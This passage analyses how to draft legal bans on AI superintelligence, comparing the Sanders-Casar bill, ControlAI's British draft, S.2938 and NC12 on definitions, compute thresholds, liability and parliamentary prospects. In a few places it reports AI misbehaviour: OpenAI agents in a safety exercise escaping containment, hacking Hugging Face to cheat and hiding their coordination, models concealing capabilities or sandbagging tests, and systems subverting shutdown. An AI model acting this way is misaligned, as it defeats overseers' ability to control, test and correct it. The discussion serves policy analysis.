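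The export limit could rise because its purpose was to control only unusually powerful machines, and each increase pleased American manufacturers. A ceiling on AI training would have to fall, and each cut would go against the industry's wishes. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the ceiling would need to fall 81-fold over the same four years.

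## Defining a prohibited capability level in a statute

A legislature that forbids a capability instead of an amount of compute does not have to lower its limit as algorithms improve. But the drafter has to describe the capability clearly enough for a developer to recognise it in advance and for a prosecutor to prove it.

A statute that bans a level of AI capability needs to settle which systems it covers, what they must not be able to do, whom or what to compare them with, what evidence counts as proof, and what developers must have known or intended to be guilty. A ban on superintelligence is hard to write because no standard exam measures it. A ban on AI lawyers would be easier, since it could prohibit anyone from knowingly building a computer program that beats the average candidate's bar exam score in an official test.

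The word "superintelligence" is too loose to use in a statute without a definition. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency NIST last updated that month, uses the term for the agency's AI research, testing and standards work.

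### How the bills define it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that shows capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to show them. It also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A statement from Sanders's office in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* replaced "match or exceed" with "surpass" and added systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

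The text of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence came out on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the ban as applying to a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press story on the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds" rather than "match" for the comparison with human performance.

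ControlAI's published draft of a British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines the prohibited system by the harm it can do and doesn't mention its intelligence. The ban covers an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That would include many spam filters, so the harm requirement is almost the only thing that narrows the ban.

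Two other texts define superintelligence without banning it. S.2938, the Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme, defines it by long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and the potential for a system to modify itself to get round human control, according to the bill-summary website Congress Docket. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, NC12, that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. The amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

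| Text | What the system can do | Compared with | What the definition measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | Humans, for the first test | Intelligence or harm |
| Sanders and Casar, bill | Exceed humans in most domains or tasks, or destroy or disempower humanity | Humans, for the first test | Intelligence or harm |
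| ControlAI's draft | Seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the authorities | The authorities' own strength | Harm through loss of control |
| S.2938 | Operate alone for long periods, outperform humans and potentially escape control by changing itself | Humans | Intelligence and loss of control together |
| NC12 | Threaten national security unaided, escape oversight and upset international stability | Nothing stated | Loss of control and harm together |

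Sanders and Casar join their two tests with "or", so a system needs to meet only one of them. S.2938 and NC12 use "and", so a developer can take a system outside the definition by removing one of the listed abilities, however alarming its other abilities are.

Under ControlAI's comparison, a system becomes illegal when it can defeat the British authorities, so the limit depends on how capable those authorities are. If the police neglected their computer security for a few years, a lawful model could become illegal without anyone changing it.

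### Which humans, and at how many tasks

One could object that the early American summary bans too much. Many researchers define artificial general intelligence as a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and some people in the industry claim that such systems already exist. If they are right, the ban would have covered products already on sale. The summary also provided for a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, so the choice of verb in the definition could have determined whether a commercial chatbot had to be destroyed.

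The later text largely addresses this complaint because it requires a system to exceed human performance, and to do so in most domains or tasks. The word "match" had some merit, though. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a thousand copies that each match a good engineer and never tire can do things that no single engineer can.

Changing the verb also leaves open which humans the model is compared with. Suppose a model takes 100 cognitive tests. It beats the average adult on 90, the average professional in each field on 60, and the world's best specialist on 20. It exceeds humans at most tasks by the first two standards but falls far short by the third. Somebody also has to write the list of tests, and the result may depend on whether they count programming as one task or fifty.

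A more precise statute could name the comparison group, list the occupations and set a percentage, much as Miotti once proposed comparing AI with human remote workers. Courts would then have a standard to apply, but developers would also know exactly which tasks a model must fail to remain legal.

### Hard cases

A leading model of December 2026 was arguably illegal under the "match or exceed" wording. Under the later wording, its status depends on which humans it is compared with. The disempowerment test probably doesn't cover it, since nobody has shown that any current model could carry out such a plan. S.2938 would require proof of all three elements, and NC12 would require a threat to international stability, which would be hard to show for a product with millions of ordinary users.

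ControlAI's draft is less reassuring for that model's developer. "Circumvent" is a much lower bar than "neutralise", and British statutes normally treat a plural as including the singular, so evading one police force might be enough if the damage to national security were serious. The definition also doesn't require the system to act alone, so a prosecutor could argue that a model qualifies because it is good enough at hacking to help a foreign spy agency break into police networks. ControlAI presumably has something far more powerful in mind. Adding "independently" to this definition would help, and the draft already defines that term carefully for other purposes.

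The American bill may cover existing models by another route. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, that list describes current frontier models. AI companies had been saying since 2025 that they couldn't rule out their models giving substantial help with biological weapons, and deception does not require unusual intelligence. Stan's account is milder and treats self-modification as a warning sign. If Roll Call's version is right, the bill needs to specify how much of each capability is prohibited, such as how much more help a model gives than a textbook, or the strict definition of superintelligence will hardly matter.

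Definitions based on intelligence exclude narrow systems. A program that plays Go or predicts how proteins fold better than any human is superhuman in only one domain, so neither the "most domains" test nor S.2938 covers it. This fits Casar's stated wish to keep AI that could bring medical breakthroughs. But these tests also exclude a program that is superhuman only at breaking into computers, even if it could disable half the country's police forces. ControlAI's definition covers that program because it is based on damage rather than general intelligence.

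A capability limit is harder to define for teams of agents, because agents that are each lawful could exceed it together. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by a Google DeepMind researcher, lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and AI that improves itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a small example of what agents can already do together. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating and their coordination.

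All these definitions apply to a system or systems, but none of the reported wordings specifies when multiple agents count as a single system. If one company runs the agents for a common purpose, a court could reasonably treat them as one system. A statute could make this explicit by counting agents under common control as one system if they share goals, memory or messages. That rule would still be hard to apply to agents from different companies that begin cooperating online, because no one developed the group. ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to operate a superintelligence, but the offence requires intention, which the agents' owners might all lack.

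The last case is a harmless model that becomes dangerous when somebody modifies it. The early American summary dealt with this by including systems that people can easily modify. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 similarly covered ammunition magazines that someone could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds. An examiner can test whether a magazine converts, but nobody can try every way of fine-tuning a model. What counts as easy also changes whenever a researcher publishes a better method, so a model that was lawful when released might become illegal months later.

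Drafters could specify how much effort to modify a released model the law should consider, for example what someone could achieve with methods known at the time of release and 1% of the original training compute. Under ControlAI's draft, the person who modifies the model is the obvious defendant, but the original developer could also be guilty of recklessly facilitating the modification. S.2938's definition includes a system's potential to modify itself, but that provision covers a dangerous change only if the model makes it, not a person.

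### Learning the answer too late

Developers can only forecast a model's abilities before they build it, so a developer may not learn that it has broken a capability ban until it tests the finished model.

A simple ban also penalizes thorough testing, because a company that tests its model may produce evidence that leads to its conviction, while one that does not may never have any evidence to hand over. In its draft, ControlAI tries to correct this by requiring the government to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidents, open to developers who took prescribed measures to avoid them.

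The draft addresses this mainly by punishing recklessness as well as intention. A developer acts recklessly if there was a substantial risk that its work could lead to a superintelligence, or help someone else develop one, and the developer either ignored that risk or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. A court would also consider whether the developer disregarded warnings or test results. The court can therefore judge what the developer knew at the time rather than what the model turned out to do, even if the model never causes harm.

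Proving that the risk was substantial is hard when experts disagree about it so widely. ControlAI's draft therefore presumes that the risk was substantial if the work produced a "material improvement" in one of several precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The intentional offence also covers activities designed to improve such a skill, and good intentions are no defence. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into computers would fall under this offence even if it wanted the model to help defend them.

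The draft treats an increase in a system's capacity as material if an expert would consider it meaningful, but it doesn't specify the baseline. If the baseline is the untrained model, almost every developer is at risk, because even a new company that trains a mediocre model from scratch raises its hacking ability from nothing to something. That company would be safe if the baseline were the best existing system. The definition is also expressly limited to the section on precautions, so a court would have to decide whether it governs the criminal offence too. Vague criminal laws are especially vulnerable to challenge in American courts, so this wording would be a poor model for an American bill.

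A drafter can also ban a research aim, which a developer knows before the work begins. ControlAI's draft bans automated AI research, meaning work to enable AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it shapes the goals or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage.

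When the draft defines precursor skills, it discounts human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no equivalent rule for approving research. A laboratory could employ someone to click "approve" without reviewing the work and argue that a natural person had approved every stage. A court might reject that argument, but the drafters could address it directly by repeating the phrase in the approval rule.

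Testing during training offers another way to find out earlier. A statute could require developers to test a model's checkpoints at set intervals and make it a crime to continue past a stopping point. That point has to be well below the forbidden level:

stopping point = forbidden level − largest gain between tests − largest underestimate by the tests

Suppose the law forbids a model that succeeds in 60% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. If a model can gain 15 percentage points between tests, and the tests can miss 20 points of ability, training has to stop at a test score of 25%, less than half the statutory limit. More frequent testing shrinks the first margin, but the second may have no reliable maximum if models can hide what they can do. S.2938 addresses this possibility in its definition of "scheming behavior", which includes an AI system deceiving humans by hiding its capabilities,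 according to Congress Docket.

A compute limit can serve as a backstop to a capability definition. Stan reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had set rules. During the pause, a developer wouldn't have to guess whether a large training run might produce a superintelligence, because the run would be illegal regardless. ControlAI's draft makes compute a precursor resource for the government to monitor but doesn't cap it, so a British developer would have to rely on its own forecast of what a run might produce.

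### Outcomes and precursors

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban by its result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), Katalina Hernandez makes the legal objection that such a rule can apply only after the harm, and after extinction no one is left to enforce it. She wants the law to prohibit measurable precursors instead, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources, and systematic deception. She also wants it to impose strict liability, which means liability without proof of intention or carelessness.

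Hernandez was partly answering TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a LessWrong post that asked whether a fuzzy definition is much of a problem. Courts routinely work with fuzzy terms. Hernandez replied that society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive one about superintelligence. She also expected an AI ban to follow the EU's AI Act, which mostly threatens companies with fines they can treat as a cost of doing business.

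This criticism applies only partly to the 2026 bills. They would allow individuals to be imprisoned, and they define superintelligence by what a system can do, so prosecutors could act before a catastrophe, just as they can charge someone for possessing a bomb. Proving the offence would still be difficult. A bomb squad can dismantle a device and explain to a jury how it would have exploded, but it is much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could disempower humanity without letting it try. Most of the British definition raises the same problem.

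Companies can also exploit a precise limit by going right up to it. Hernandez describes multinational companies that avoid tax this way and have their auditors show that they never crossed the legal line. Tax codes are among the most precise laws there are. A company that doesn't know exactly what conduct is punishable by prison may keep a greater distance than one with an exact figure, at least if it believes the government will prosecute. Companies could also cheat on tests of precursor abilities in the usual way, by training a model to do badly on them.

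Her nuclear and missile examples are of limited help because the numbers work more like trigger thresholds than prohibitions. She cites 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as bright lines that treaties have drawn. International inspectors use those amounts to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect, and a country that diverts 7 kg to a weapon has still broken its promises. The limit she gives for missiles, a 500 kg payload carried 300 km, comes from a voluntary export arrangement. The nuclear examples do support her broader point that governments control nuclear weapons largely by monitoring the ingredients.

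Strict liability is the most doubtful part of the proposal. Hernandez points to American export controls, under which the government can penalise a company without proving intent, but a prison sentence requires a wilful violation. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to convict a man of possessing an unregistered machine gun, prosecutors had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison. Someone who trains a model without knowing its abilities is in a similar position. Strict liability is therefore better suited to fines and licence withdrawals, while prison should require intention or recklessness.

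### Embryos and atomic weapons

Britain has shown that a legislature can set a measurable limit on research it finds troubling. Since 1990 its law has banned keeping a human embryo in the laboratory after the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Because people could disagree about when the streak appears, Parliament added that it counts as having appeared no later than 14 days after the process of creating the embryo began, not counting time in the freezer. Laboratories can therefore comply by counting days, and inspectors can check that they did from the laboratory's records alone.

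The limit also did little to restrict research when Parliament adopted it. Nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped. Once the limit began to restrict research, pressure to extend it grew, and in 2024 the British fertility regulator recommended a new limit of 28 days. Scientists have meanwhile learned to make embryo-like structures from stem cells, to which the 14-day rule does not apply. So a new technique can fall outside even a very clear limit, much as better algorithms make a compute ceiling less effective.

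The 14-day rule works because human embryos develop on much the same timetable everywhere. But two AI training runs of the same length, or with the same compute, can produce models with very different abilities, so a developer cannot tell from the length of a run when to stop.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone outside the government's own programme to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon. It defines such a weapon mainly by purpose, as a device that uses atomic energy and is principally meant to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The Act sets no minimum explosive yield, so the ban doesn't draw a bright line. This causes little trouble because nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident while working on something else useful.

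A company could build a superintelligence without knowing it, while trying to make a better office assistant, so a ban limited to people who know what they are building would miss the case that worries many supporters most. The ban on nuclear weapons is also supported by separate rules that require licences for plutonium and enriched uranium, without which a would-be bomb-maker can do very little. Compute is the closest equivalent for AI, but the amount needed for a given capability may fall by two-thirds in a year, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since the 1950s.

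## The superintelligence bill in the British Parliament

The British superintelligence bill would ban superintelligence and have the government monitor the inputs needed to build it, much as nuclear weapons law bans the weapons and monitors their materials. Compute is one of the monitored inputs, but the bill does not cap it. ControlAI wrote the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

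### The draft and the bill

ControlAI published its draft, titled the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) gives the title of Sobel's bill without the word "Security". The stated purpose of Sobel's bill, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", matches the opening of ControlAI's draft.

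Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, explains that an MP can introduce a bill like this with only a title and a short summary, and supply the clauses later. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, treats Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft as the same text and quotes ControlAI's definition. They may well be the same, but every clause described below comes from ControlAI's draft, and Sobel could present MPs with something different.

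### Resources, skills and accelerants

The central ban in ControlAI's draft covers any AI system that could seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the authorities. Most of the rest of the draft deals with precursors, which the Home Secretary would list in regulations.

A precursor resource is a measurable input that developers need to build a superintelligence, and compute must be listed as one. The draft defines compute as computing capacity on chips made mainly for AI, so the term refers to the hardware someone has, not the number of operations used to train a model. The Home Secretary would designate suppliers, starting with the largest, and they would have to record their customers, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. The government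 would then know who had enough chips for a very large training run, but nobody would have to report the FLOP of any particular run.

A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The four compulsory ones, which include hacking and manipulating people, count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against materially improving these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and manage other abilities that carry over into them. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament evidence that they were adequate and no stricter than needed to address the threat.

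As a precaution, a minister could try to prescribe a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, because training a smaller model is one way to avoid making it better at hacking. But the minister would have to justify the number, and compute has become a weaker guide to a model's ability.

A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The regulations must list automated AI research as one, and deliberately pursuing it would then be a crime. Prosecutors would not have to show that the research succeeded or produced a dangerous model. The offence also has no minimum project size. A university group that built an agent to design and run its own experiments on a tiny language model could commit the same crime as a frontier lab and face the same possible life sentence. A compute threshold would have been an easy way to exempt such projects.

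The Home Secretary could add more research goals later. ControlAI presumably meant this to require a vote in Parliament, but the relevant clause refers to the wrong subsection. Under a literal reading, the default procedure would apply, and the addition would stand unless Parliament objected. The Home Secretary could then create, without a vote, a new crime punishable by life imprisonment.

### Offences and penalties

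A person commits the main offence by intentionally working to develop a superintelligence or help someone develop one, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. The table shows the maximum penalties.

| Conduct | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a superintelligence (intentionally or recklessly), or intentionally deploying or operating one | Life imprisonment | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
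| Intentionally pursuing a listed accelerant | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Failing to take prescribed precautions | A fine that ministers would set | A fine that ministers would set |
| Concealing information, obstructing inspectors or defying a notice | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |
| Failing to keep or submit compute records | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |

The percentage applies instead of the £18 million once a company's turnover passes £180 million. For the offences in the top two rows, a court can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues.

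Employees who are partly responsible for their company's offence would also be guilty of it. To avoid conviction, an employee would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were part of, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A judge would consider seniority when sentencing, so a director could face a harsher sentence than a junior engineer.

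The draft also gives good-faith whistleblowers immunity, but only from prosecution under the bill's enforcement part. The offence of developing a superintelligence is in a different part. An engineer who reported a secret project and admitted working on it might therefore be immune from prosecution for obstructing an inspector but not for developing a superintelligence, which carries a life sentence. This looks like a drafting error that would be easy to fix.

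The bans bind the Crown as well as private companies. As the bill is drafted, Britain's intelligence agencies could not lawfully train a better hacking model for their own use.

### A model that gets better at hacking

Suppose the regulations are in force and a company in London trains a new coding model. The previous version could break into 10% of a set of simulated networks without help, and the new one can break into 45%. An expert would almost certainly call that a material improvement in a precursor skill.

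If the company trained the model on hacking exercises and rewarded it for breaking in, it committed the intentional offence.

If the company only wanted an AI that was better at programming, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. They would start with the draft's presumption of substantial risk. It is unclear whether the company could rebut it, because the clause on substantial risk, unlike the one on precautions, doesn't expressly allow for evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would not have behaved as the company did.

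Much would then depend on the prescribed precautions. If the rules required the company to filter working attack code out of its training data, for example, and it had not done so, that could be enough to establish recklessness unless the company had evidence to the contrary. If it had followed all the rules, the court would also consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company had acted on warnings. If an intermediate version had broken into 30% of the networks halfway through training, finishing the run without changing anything would count against the company. Locking the finished model in a secure data centre would not help much, because the court would give no credit for extra precautions that manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing its creation.

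The company's more basic problem is that programming and hacking use many of the same techniques. The rules must cover abilities that carry over into a precursor skill, as programming obviously does. A strict Home Secretary could make it almost impossible to improve a coding model lawfully. A more lenient one could set the threshold for a material improvement so high that a jump from 10% to 45% would not reach it, although a court could still disagree. The draft requires the burden on developers to be proportionate to the risk, but a developer could not tell from the Act alone whether its next product would be legal.

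If the company's worldwide turnover was £2 billion, a conviction could cost it £200 million, plus about £274,000 for every further day. Whether the company would lose the model is less certain. The court must confiscate and normally destroy anything used in or produced by the development of a superintelligence, but a model that is good at hacking is not necessarily a step in developing one.

The company might avoid prosecution through the self-reporting scheme. But the Act would come into force three months after royal assent, while the government would have six months to set up the scheme. For up to three months, an honest developer could be prosecuted for the main offence with no scheme to protect it.

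### Stopping the work

A criminal trial could take years, and an AI company can train and release several models in that time. The Home Secretary's powers to stop work immediately would therefore probably do more to prevent a superintelligence than the threat of prison.

The bill's powers include a suspension notice, which can order a developer to stop an activity or stop using particular chips. To issue one, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The notice must specify how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum.

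An emergency direction can impose the same restrictions on a developer that has followed every rule. It requires a reasonable belief that a model's precursor skills have reached, or are approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. Each direction lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so a company would have to seek judicial review.

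Inspectors could also enter a developer's premises and test its models. They could forbid the developer from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass them.

All the offences require activity in the United Kingdom, but it is enough for a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work to happen there. A London team that designed a model and trained it in a data centre in Texas could therefore be liable, as could an executive in California who directed the team. The bill doesn't apply to a company that does all the work abroad.

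The draft relies on diplomacy to address work abroad. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. It would also have to prepare plans in case a superintelligence appears in Britain or elsewhere, and test them in an exercise every six months.

### The campaign in Parliament

Sobel had been arguing for a ban since at least December 2025. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he complained that the government had still not introduced a bill on advanced AI, although Labour had promised regulation in its manifesto. He wanted the bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and create a system to enforce the ban.

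Ministers were cautious. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but noted that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the same sentence in an answer that Parallel Parliament also reproduces. He said the job of the government's AI Security Institute was to gather evidence about the risks.

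In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The later bill had the same main aims.

On 29 January, Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), one speaker repeated Baroness Harding's point that Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research before science had made it necessary, and that this helped set a standard for other countries. That is a good reason to legislate early, but it doesn't show what the law should contain.

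The minister who replied argued instead that Britain's safety depends on being competitive in AI. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the minister on a fund of more than £500 million for British start-ups and five zones for building data centres faster. A ban on superintelligence need not stop either plan, but the coding model example shows why a government with these plans might worry about the rules on precursor skills. Five days later, Lord Leong acknowledged for the government that some experts expected AI to surpass human abilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

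Sobel also proposed NC12, an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. "NC" stands for "new clause", a proposed addition to a bill already before Parliament, so it doesn't need its own place in the timetable. In comments to The Telegraph that ControlAI reproduces, Sobel compared the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence could do to a nuclear strike. NC12 would have let ministers respond to such a system, but would not have banned building one. The amendment does not appear to have become law.

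By September, Sobel was presenting the issue as one of sovereignty. In his Commons speech, which Pinsent Masons quotes, he called a superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that more than 125 parliamentarians had joined a coalition that regards superintelligence as a security threat and supports ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is a little under a tenth of the two Houses. On 11 September a smaller group of more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill itself and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that the group came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

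### The government's answer

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. In July they had promised the Lords a "regulation for growth" bill to help the country benefit from AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month after Sobel's speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as wanting to lead the world on AI regulation but struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

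Burnham moved closer to the campaigners' position on 30 November. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to what ControlAI's draft calls automated AI research. Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

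The statement did not endorse Sobel's bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Sobel and ControlAI want the domestic ban first, as a step towards a treaty. Passing it would show other governments that Britain would accept the restrictions it was asking of them, but it would also restrict British developers before any other country had agreed to restrict its own. A promise to keep humans in control can require much less than a ban, since a government could try to keep it through testing and oversight while companies kept building more capable systems.

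### Waiting for a second reading

The bill's next step is its second reading, the first full debate on whether MPs support it in principle. Stan reported in September that this would happen on 13 November. But Sobel's bill isn't among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day, or among the 28 that UK Parliament listed for 4 December.

MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but most of these fail for lack of time. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for them, and MPs who win a ballot get priority, but Sobel's bill did not come through the ballot. Other members can also fill the list with their own bills. One Conservative MP had 13 of the 22 bills listed for 13 November.

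Debate on these Fridays ends at 2.30 pm. MPs can then approve the remaining bills without debate, but only if nobody shouts "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records one bill after another being blocked at this point, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks. A car park bill with the same title was still waiting for its second reading on the list for 13 November 2026. An MP would surely object if a bill that would imprison AI developers for life reached this stage.

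Even if Sobel got his debate, an opponent could keep talking until time ran out. To force a vote, his side would need at least 100 MPs in the chamber on a Friday, when most are in their constituencies. The letter to Burnham had more than 70 signatures, but some were from peers, who cannot vote in the Commons.

Government support would solve most of these problems, because ministers can give a bill time and tell their MPs to vote for it. Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* counted 185 private members' bills stuck in their initial stages in the summer of 2025, and noted that every government bill since 1986 had passed its second reading.

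Sobel's bill has reached introduction, the second stage on the five-stage scale for judging proposals. Parliament has begun to discuss the idea, but the Lords debates took place months before there was a bill, and the bill itself has had only a ten-minute speech, not a second reading. The government opposes it, and neither House has voted on its contents. The bill could still get another Friday for debate, but it will lapse at the end of the parliamentary session unless MPs pass it or ministers adopt it.

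## Bills in the US Congress and other legislatures

The American superintelligence bill, unlike the British one, would stop training runs because of their size. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, links to the official text of the Senate version, S.5493.

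The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on "advanced" AI, ban systems with certain warning traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the rules.

### A temporary ceiling at 10^25 FLOP

A training compute threshold defines the pause. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes advanced AI systems as those trained with 10^25 or more floating-point operations. The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, testing a model or writing a safety plan would not make a training run that large lawful, so the pause is a temporary compute ceiling.

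After the pause, the figure would become the threshold for licensing, and companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would also require them to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Because the charter covers sales as well as training, it could apply to older models such as the original GPT-4, which exceeds the threshold.

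The pause has no fixed end date, and new agencies can take a long time to become fully operational. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. If "fully staffed" includes a confirmed secretary, senators could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm one. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing minimal rules.

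A long pause would also become less strict as algorithms improved, unless Congress lowered the figure.

### From the summary to the text

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September had no FLOP figure. It promised a pause on "advanced AI development" without defining the term, and some people interpreted it very broadly. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post on X that announced a stop to all AI development in the United States and had more than 300,000 views within hours. The later FLOP figure makes the pause much narrower, since only about a dozen developers were known to have reached it by mid-2025.

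The sponsors also narrowed their definition of superintelligence, which no longer covers a system that only matches human performance. In other respects, the bill's text is broader than the summary. The summary mentioned a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and left other dangerous capabilities to the new agency, which would monitor models for those capabilities and supervise their removal.

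The text bans some of those capabilities outright. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six examples, according to Reason. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and using the system only inside a company counts as deploying it. The examples include:

- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
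- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

This ban applies to any system with one of the traits, so a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP can still violate it. The words "possess" and "fund" also extend the ban well beyond the big laboratories. A graduate student who downloads a freely available model that is good at hacking would possess a banned system, and an investor who backs a company because its models speed up AI research would be funding one.

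The precursor ban could also leave the charter scheme with little practical use. Under the bill's text, the department could not charter a model with a banned trait, however careful the developer was. Laboratories already use their best models to write code and run experiments, so many of the models that most need a charter might be unable to get one. For these models, the bill would set a permanent capability ceiling well below superintelligence.

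Reason argues that the bill would outlaw today's frontier models by its sponsors' own account, because their September press release said that current AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court would give the statute's wording more weight than a press release. A judge could read "automate" as requiring a model to do the whole process of AI research, and the bill would then not cover a coding assistant that handles parts of it.

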